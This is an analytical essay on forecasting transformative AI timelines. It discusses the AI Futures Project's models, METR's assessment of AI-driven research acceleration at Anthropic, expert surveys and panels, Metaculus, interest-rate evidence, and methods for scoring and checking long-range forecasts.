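Companies know their revenue far more exactly than their uplift, so the August update also used revenue. It relates the leading AI developer's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster guesses what the leading company's annual revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder, and the model predicts when AI will reach the matching score.

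A company's revenue also depends on the share of its computing power it uses to serve customers and how much profit it makes on them, and the method leaves out both. If a company moved chips from research to serving customers, its revenue would rise while its research slowed, and the forecast would move the wrong way.

Total revenue can also seem to accelerate when no company is growing any faster. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8x in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic 10x, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. For example, two companies of equal size that grow 3.5x and 10x a year have combined growth of 6.8x in the first year and 8.3x in the second.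 The forecasters used growth of 5x to 7x for the leading company because they expected Anthropic to slow down soon.

Kokotajlo was struck that task length, research speed-up and revenue gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and this made him somewhat more confident. I would give the agreement less weight than he does.

He chose the inputs for all three methods himself, and the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

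In August, the three forecasters' final medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, assuming that development went as fast as technically feasible. Lifland's median had been mid-2032 in December 2025. Most of that change had probably happened by the group's April update, since Lifland and colleagues described their August dates as only slightly earlier than before. Lifland's 80% interval still ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

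### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Three months later the forecasters had evidence from inside a leading company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work, from mid-August to late October, by a small team examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed staffing data, employee surveys, training computation and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not try out the unreleased models itself. METR takes no payment for such work, though *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that AI companies give METR free use of their models.

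Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the published part of the basis for this estimate. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how benchmark task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x.

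Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look bigger. Unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible, and Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the newest ones raised an earlier estimate of 1.7x to 1.9x. A single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, with no change in the trend, no longer fits the data well. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. dprkay adds that the pattern could be noise, since the error bars are very wide. Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, but the public data can't distinguish a doubling from a speed-up closer to 1.5x.

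METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80% figure is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

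Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and point out where they depended on redacted material. Still, outsiders can recalculate the 1.9x from published scores but not the 80%. Anthropic's own public account had been incomplete. In August it said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two, but in the private version of the same report it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible.

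### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

A company has to speed up its researchers by much more than a factor of two to make progress twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimated the required speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Suppose algorithms and training computation each supplied half of the growth in effective compute before the acceleration. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If algorithms had supplied two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widened the range to between two and three times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

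Researchers need computation to test their ideas, so extra labour alone has a limited effect. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computation for experiments)

If the computation for experiments stays on its old trend, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Anthropic cannot hire people fast enough to compensate, so the contribution from AI has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra guessed that after several months of this, the uplift to labour might need to be about 10x, though she thought it could be much more or less. She meant that each researcher would get ten days of work done in a day, which is a stronger uplift than having ten times as many staff because it avoids the trouble of coordinating with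 nine other people.

Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If 12x were the true coding uplift in October, Kokotajlo's August formula would put the Automated Coder about four months away, in February 2027, so it would be odd to accept the poll figure without taking that date seriously.

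Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed reasoning like Cotra's and then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he pointed out that METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation but not in computation for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more computation to test their ideas, so Cotra's assumption that computation for experiments stayed on trend is probably wrong.

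Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a formula from Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and research computation has an exponent of 0.45. If research computation stays on trend, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes 3.5 to 7.4 times the labour. If computation rises by the same factor as labour, the same speed-up takes only two to three times as much of each. Tadepalli concluded that AI accounted for less than half of the acceleration.

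Whether progress sped up because of better models or more computation matters for a forecast, even if Anthropic added the computation because AI had made its researchers more productive, and AI therefore arguably caused the whole acceleration. A company can give every researcher a better model at once, but it has to buy or divert chips to run more experiments, and it can't do that at an increasing rate for long. If Tadepalli is right, the legislator also has more influence over the pace of progress, because limits on computation for research would slow it considerably.

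He had a second reason to doubt the large uplifts. Under Greenblatt's model, a company whose researchers worked seven times faster with AI would rather lose 98% of them than go without it. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x. But OpenAI's question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, a capable model from December 2025, so the answers leave out GPT-5.2's contribution. The true uplift is probably well above 1.3x, though that doesn't make 10x likely.

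Google DeepMind's recent return to the frontier is also hard to reconcile with the view that a company's internal AI now largely determines how fast it progresses. Tadepalli asks how DeepMind caught up on public benchmarks if its internal models were weaker than those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The November forecast

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues converted the findings into an input for their model. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, counted in proportional terms, it makes progress about 1.7 times (2^0.8) as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large in November.

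The forecasters used several methods, and all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone substantially and deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Lifland's forecast changed more, since his August median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
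|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7x acceleration | February 2027 |

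These five methods are less independent than they appear because they rely heavily on data from one company. The uplift figures come from the same kind of staff reports that METR had called very loose evidence.

For the last row, the forecasters used a standard technique: they ran the model many times with different inputs, discarded the runs that contradicted what they had since observed, and checked when the milestone arrived in the rest. Fewer than one run in 25 remained, even on Kokotajlo's settings. When a model gives such a low probability to something that then happens, either the world is unusual in a way the model allowed for, or the model is wrong. Filtering the runs assumes the first. The forecasters take the second possibility seriously and looked for a mistake, but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the model to match an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, the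 date moved later.

The filter also treats 1.7x as if it were a measurement. At the low end of METR's range, the acceleration is 1.3x, and attributing 80% of it to AI gives 1.23x. Greenblatt had expected between 1.15x and 1.3x for the year, so that result would hardly have surprised him. If METR is right about the doubling but AI accounts for only half of it, the figure is 1.41x. The authors estimated how unlikely 1.7x had been, but anyone using their forecast needs to know how it would change at 1.2x or 1.4x.

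In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecast dates should move earlier but put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He thought that people who revised their forecasts sharply in November had mostly been slow to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x about six weeks before METR reported.

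Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's assessment supports this forecast much less directly. Tadepalli points out that the assessment concerns the automation of AI research, and that many people with late timelines accept that AI may soon do such research but doubt that other white-collar work will follow quickly. They think AI would still need data from fields where tasks are harder to specify and results take longer to collect.

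Tom Davidson, who built the successor to the biological anchors model, drew a similar distinction. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he shifted strongly towards expecting early full automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, in which automated research keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He argued that extra labour had already doubled the pace of research without a shortage of computation, and that this rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. That argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right that computation for experiments grew along with labour. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computation could slow research later.

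## Reading expert surveys and forecasting panels

A survey collects people's conclusions without the reasoning behind them, so readers can't adjust an input and see how the forecast date changes, as Kokotajlo did with Cotra's spreadsheet. They can still find out who answered and how the question was worded, and check the arithmetic that turned thousands of replies into a single forecast year.

### The AI Impacts surveys

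AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known series of expert surveys. Its 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), received replies from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the next two rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with 738 replies in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when they wrote to authors from six conferences and journals instead of two.

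The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to judge feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A different random group was asked about the "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows when the combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

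| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The expected date for AI to be able to do every task barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey added new venues, but they don't explain the shift, because researchers from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. Expectations changed far less for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Across the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but even allowing for that, the changes seem too small to account for the 13-year shift.

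The 69-year gap between the two rows is odder, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could still need a person. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may well have led them to give later dates.

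The surveys also tested how the format of a question affects the answers. Half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half received three years and supplied the probabilities. In 2023, the first group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task within 17 years, and the second group's gave the same chance within 34. AI Impacts could therefore have published either 2040 or 2057 from the same population of researchers. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers, so AI Impacts weighted them equally and published 2047.

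Anyone who quotes 2047 as the experts' date is using the question about tasks rather than the one about occupations, and is giving equal weight to two question formats whose answers differ by 17 years.

### Turning answers into one curve

Each respondent gave only three points, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. To get a probability for every year, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's points. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and found the year when the average passed 50%.

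A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points, so a fitted curve can misstate a respondent's forecast. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the example of a respondent who put the chance within 150 years at 90%, while the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Such errors hardly affected the combined result, but the method of averaging affected it a lot.

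Suppose five researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2050 at 0%, 5%, 10%, 90% and 95%. The mean is 40%, which none of them believes, and the median is 10%. Adamczewski found a similar split in answers about the automation of every occupation, with one large cluster of respondents near zero and another near certainty for 2080 and 2100.

He preferred the median, though he had very little confidence that it was the better choice, and he pooled the questions about tasks and occupations. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published curve for tasks reached 20% in 2031, 17 years earlier than his. For the legislator, who needs to know about early arrival, that difference probably matters more than the difference between the medians.

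Adamczewski advises against reporting a single year. He would also report how far the respondents disagree. A quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. This spread is more useful than any of the medians because it shows that a large minority of the field expects full automation well within a career, while another large minority nearly rules it out.

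These results are now three years old. In October 2025, Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the results of a fourth survey, from 2024, were coming soon, but they do not seem to have appeared.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a more frequent survey in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. The survey also includes a sample of the public. Many of the same people answer each wave, so the institute can tell whether results shifted because people changed their minds or because different people responded.

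In Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI, using its demanding definition. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It is tempting to report this as even odds of AGI by 2050. But the 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI comes after 2100 or never, so it has to be combined with the 80%:

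chance by a given year = chance before 2100 × chance by that year, if it comes before 2100

| By | Chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the probability is spread evenly between the rows for 2050 and 2065, the experts' unconditional median is in the late 2050s. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens halfway between those rows. By the same arithmetic, the superforecasters' chance of AGI by 2047 is about 40%.

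This calculation is approximate because it multiplies two group medians that may come from different people. For example, three panelists might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 50%, 90% and 30%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. Multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives 47.5%, 72% and 15%, with a median of 47.5%. With the individual answers, the institute could multiply each panelist's pair first and then take the median.

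LEAP's question was whether and when more than half of its panelists would agree that AGI exists, so the panelists were also forecasting each other's judgments. An expert who expects her colleagues to be slow to admit that AGI exists should give a later date than her own estimate of when it will arrive.

An earlier question of this kind caused confusion. The institute asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid", then reported the average answer, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows how much a belief about AI can differ from a forecast about the panel. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel would call progress rapid with 90% probability if it was and 20% if it wasn't. They should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 36% (0.23 ×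 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2).

The institute corrected its report, but in December Wladawsky-Berger (2025) was still giving the figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute's researchers defended asking about the panel's verdict on the grounds that someone can eventually score such a forecast, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. That is a good reason, but titotal is right that the institute should also ask experts directly what they believe.

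Another Wave 8 question may be more useful than the AGI question to someone worried about transformative AI. Panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, with electricity as an example of level 8, agriculture of level 9 and the rise of humans of level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance of level 9 or 10. They therefore considered an impact at least as large as agriculture's by 2040 more likely than AGI by 2039, which works out at about 20%. The comparison is rough because the 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians. If Karnofsky's definition matters for a decision, the AGI forecast probably gives too late a date.

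The experts gave late dates for AGI but still expected AI to keep improving in the near term. In the same wave, their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030. They must think that getting from such a system to one that outperforms professionals in every non-physical occupation will take much more work. The AI Futures Project expects much of that work to go quickly once AI can do AI research.

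The panel gave these answers six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Later waves have dealt mainly with other subjects. Wave 9, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered major harms, and Wave 10 covered benefits. The 2050 date therefore appears to be the panel's latest, and it doesn't show how the experts reacted to the November evidence.

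### Whose judgement counts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy professionals. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, and found that the differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group.

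Experts' forecasts differ widely. When LEAP asked experts what share of new US drug sales in 2040 would come from AI-discovered drugs, the top quarter forecast 50% and the bottom quarter 10%, according to Wladawsky-Berger. A funder who consults one economist and one computer scientist will therefore learn little about what their professions as a whole expect.

Skill at forecasting doesn't clearly favour one side either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey wave from late 2025 in which experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed the experts tended to expect more progress. By Wave 8, the superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and eight-hour tasks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that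 the two groups had been about equally accurate on near-term questions.

An early date from superforecasters may also mean less than it seems. Their median forecast for when AI would beat a superforecaster baseline on a forecasting benchmark was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many who predicted an early win thought it would mean little, partly because the benchmark has many data-heavy questions on weather, sport and finance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in this interpretation, but it quotes respondents' comments in support.

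AI researchers know the technology, but only 7.6% of respondents to the AI Impacts surveys said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have dominated the results. It also means that most of the dates were quick guesses, which may be why they changed so much with the wording of the questions.

Selection bias was a bigger problem in older surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of the survey's 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and only 29 were among the field's most cited authors. People who choose to work on AGI are likely to think it can be achieved fairly soon.

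AI Impacts took more care in recruiting for its 2023 survey. It wrote to about 20,000 authors, offered payment, and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 15% took part. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so AI Impacts thinks a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. That bias looks small compared with the effect of how the questions were worded.

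Nobody has found a group of forecasters without some reason to lean one way. The leaders of AI companies, who in 2025 were predicting human-level AI by 2026 to 2029, can see unreleased systems, but they also raise money on the promise of rapid progress. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* observed that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety. Academics may have built careers on methods that would soon become obsolete if timelines were short. These possible biases are a reason to look for the evidence behind a claim, but they don't show whether timelines are short or long.

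### Metaculus

A survey is out of date by the time it is published. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time, so the combined figure can follow the news. Grace and colleagues record the Metaculus median for AGI as 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. That eight-year shift in two years is useful evidence of how fast opinion was changing, but no 2025 survey of researchers could confirm or contradict it on the same question.

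Metaculus scores its users' forecasts, which should discourage careless answers. But it can't score a forecast about AGI by 2040 until AGI arrives or the deadline passes, so for now a user who is badly wrong loses very little.

Metaculus users also select themselves. A commenter on titotal's post described the site as aggressive about AI and popular in communities where many people expect AGI soon. If so, its forecasters have probably read the same essays and models. Agreement between Metaculus and the AI Futures Project would then be weak evidence that either is right.

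### Reading a date from interest rates

Some economists have tried to infer AI timelines from market prices, because investors lose money when they are wrong. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made the best-known attempt in 2023, using real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation).

If people expect to be much richer in twenty years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If they expect to be dead, they have no reason to save for that date at all. Either belief should push up the rate that borrowers must pay. A simplified version of the standard formula is:

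real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction

θ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, θ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If growth rises to 10%, the rate rises to 11%.

A long-term bond's yield is the average of the rates expected over its life. If investors were sure that growth would jump to 10% in twenty years, a thirty-year bond would pay about 5.7%, the average of twenty years at 3% and ten years at 11%. If they expected the jump in ten years, it would pay about 8.3%. Long-term real rates in early 2023 were far too low for such expectations, so the three economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years.

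The argument holds only if investors have thought about AI and can profit from their views. Someone who expected AI to transform the economy by 2035 could bet that long-term bond prices would fall, but would make money only once other investors agreed. If that took ten years, the investor might run out of money first. A bet that pays off just before human extinction is not worth much, although the investor could still borrow money and spend it beforehand.

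Interest rates might not rise even if everyone expected AI to increase growth. A worker who thinks AI will take her job has a strong reason to save more, and so does anyone who believes only existing shareholders will benefit. Their extra saving would push rates down. High rates would also be hard to interpret, because government borrowing or a boom in building data centres could raise them without any change in what investors believed about AGI.

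The most serious difficulty is that an interest rate reflects beliefs about growth and extinction but doesn't show when investors expect the technology to arrive. Karger, Halperin and colleagues asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, the economists forecast GDP growth of only 3.5% by 2050, compared with about 2.5% in their ordinary forecast. In the formula above, that difference adds one percentage point to the interest rate. Investors who agreed with these economists could expect extremely capable AI within four years and still lend at rates that look normal.

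## Judging a forecast before its date arrives

A reader in 2026 can judge a forecast for 2045, which nobody can score yet, by checking how the forecaster has done on questions with earlier deadlines, whether the forecasting model's inputs were right, whether the model would have predicted the recent past, and how its predicted dates have changed. These checks build on the way people score forecasts that have come due.

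### Scoring probabilities

The most common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two people forecast the same ten events. The cautious one gives every event a 60% chance, and the bold one gives every event 90%.

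| Events that happen | Cautious forecaster's score | Bold forecaster's score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the cautious forecaster scores 0.16 on each of the eight events that happen and 0.36 on each of the other two, an average of 0.20. The bold forecaster scores 0.01 eight times and 0.81 twice, an average of 0.17. She wins despite being overconfident, because her forecast was closer to the true rate of 80%. If one fewer event happens, the cautious forecaster wins, so ten questions are far too few to tell which of them is better.

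Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, but a forecaster can be well calibrated and still not be useful. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives the example of an imaginary market in which half of all shares rise each month. Someone who gives every share a 50% chance of rising is perfectly calibrated and will never make any money. A useful forecaster also needs resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't, and the Brier score rewards both calibration and resolution.

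In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) recommend the logarithmic score for rare disasters. The score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.81. But their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, so the more dismissive forecaster does twice as badly.

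A timeline forecast can be split into yes-or-no questions. The invented forecast in the first section gave the milestone a 22% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, which will score 0.05 if it hasn't arrived by then and 0.61 if it has. Adding questions for 2029, 2030 and every later year doesn't give a proper sample, because a single arrival date settles them all.

Scoring only the questions that have already resolved can also mislead. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* notes that when most questions in a set have distant dates, the first to resolve tend to be those where the event came early. A fairer check includes the unresolved questions and compares how many have resolved by now with how many the forecasters expected.

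### The short-range record

A forecaster's record on questions about next year can show whether she is calibrated and knows the subject, but it is much weaker evidence about her forecast for 2045. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the first superforecasters, were about events one to six months away, and Muehlhauser thinks we can learn little from them about forecasts of ten years or more.

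Open Philanthropy's staff, who forecast the results of their own grants, seemed to do as well on longer-range questions as on shorter ones. Prieto analysed 743 of their forecasts and found an average Brier score of 0.217. They were reasonably well calibrated, except that events they thought more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time (there were just eight of these). But only 13% of the forecasts looked four or more years ahead. The staff also chose their own questions and usually scored their own answers. Prieto suspects that they avoided long-range questions that looked too hard, which would hide any loss of accuracy.

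A good short-range record can also come from assuming that nothing dramatic will happen. In 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 5%, and the others averaged 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if a nuclear war had broken out. Similarly, someone who predicts every year that AI won't transform the economy will have an excellent record until it does.

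Even if one group of forecasters is more skilled, that may not help with the question that matters. The specialists put the chance of nuclear war within fifty years at 29% and the others put it at 30%, so knowing which group had the better record would have changed the estimate by only one percentage point.

### Testing the inputs and the past

A forecast can start from a figure that is already wrong. In 2001, Ray Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He based this on the claim that it was already rising by almost half a year annually. Dan Luu, a blogger who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, points out that the actual figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Readers could have found this error in 2001, without waiting ten years for the prediction to fail.

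Checking a forecast's inputs is better at exposing a bad forecast than at confirming a good one. A model can combine correct inputs wrongly, and nobody can yet check some inputs, such as the amount of computation needed for transformative AI.

Running a model on past data tests how its parts work together. The tester gives it only what people knew at the end of 2023, for example, and compares its forecasts for 2024 to 2026 with what happened. The tester should also compare the model's forecasts with those from a simple method, such as extending the earlier trend, because almost any model will look good on a quantity that has been rising steadily.

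People who build a model today know what happened after 2023, though, and may have chosen its structure to fit those events. Predicting data that didn't exist when the model was built is a harder test. The AI Futures Project's model was tested this way in November 2026 and did badly, if METR was right about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research.

Past data also can't distinguish between models that fit it equally well. The two fastest curves in the earlier table of time horizons are only a month apart after three doublings, a gap that measurement noise could easily hide, but they end almost two years apart.

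### Watching the revisions

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 but fully expects next year's models to persuade her to say 50%. She should say 50% now, because her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one.

She could instead expect to end up at either 50% or 10%, with equal probability. The average is 30%, so her present forecast is right. It will move, but she can't predict the direction, and a large change next year would not indicate an error. A forecast that keeps moving in the same direction is more suspicious, because she could have noticed the pattern and made the rest of the change at once.

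The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that even a rational forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of a revision. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, spread evenly over the next four years. She has a 97.5% chance of getting through the first year without AGI and lowering her forecast to 7.7%, and a 2.5% chance of seeing AGI arrive and raising it to 100%. The average, weighted by probability, is still 10%, but she will most likely make a series of small reductions.

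Such predictable movement has limits. Carlsmith points out that you should never be more than 50% confident that your probability for something will later double. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance, and is fairly sure that the next few models will move her to 10%, has therefore made a mistake. Carlsmith was writing about the risk of an AI catastrophe. He had seen people become much more worried after trying GPT-4, and thought that anyone who had expected AI to improve that much should have been worried already.

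Median dates are a poor basis for this test because they move as time passes. In the invented forecast, if 2028 ends without the milestone, the median moves from 2032 to 2034 even though the forecaster hasn't changed her mind. It is better to track the probability that a fixed event happens by a fixed date, and to start a new series whenever the event's definition changes.

AI forecasts give mixed evidence of drift. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026*, people moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, which isn't a steady drift. The Metaculus forecast had earlier fallen from about fifty years away to about five, which looks more like a slow reaction to evidence. But most of those forecasters were responding to the same few surprises, so a thousand of them moving together may be little more evidence than one person moving. A single history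 can't show whether they were slow to learn or faced several real surprises in a row.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a related test of whether people change their minds too much. They add up the squares of all the changes in a person's probability. If a rational forecaster starts at p and eventually learns the answer, this total should average p(1 − p). For a forecaster who starts at 50%, that is 0.25, the same total as a single jump to 0% or 100%.

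The test needs a lot of data. Even with the tightest cutoff Augenblick and Rabin could prove, a forecast starting at 50% would have to swing by 20 percentage points about 52 times to show with 95% confidence that a single forecaster was irrational. Across more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical questions, they found 20% more movement than rational forecasters would show. Some of the excess may be random error in how people report their beliefs. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that such error can make even a rational forecaster appear to overreact.

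Augenblick and Rabin also proved that a series of expected values, such as mean arrival dates, can't show that a forecaster is irrational without some measure of her uncertainty. A ten-year revision is surprising if she was sure of her date to within two years, but not if she thought it could be off by fifty. A forecaster who ignores all news and gives the same probability every year will never show drift, so passing this test is no evidence of accuracy.

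### The record of long-range forecasts

A good general track record of forecasting decades ahead would be a reason to trust AI timelines despite the weakness of these checks. In 2019 Muehlhauser looked for evidence of one in past forecasting exercises but learned little from them.

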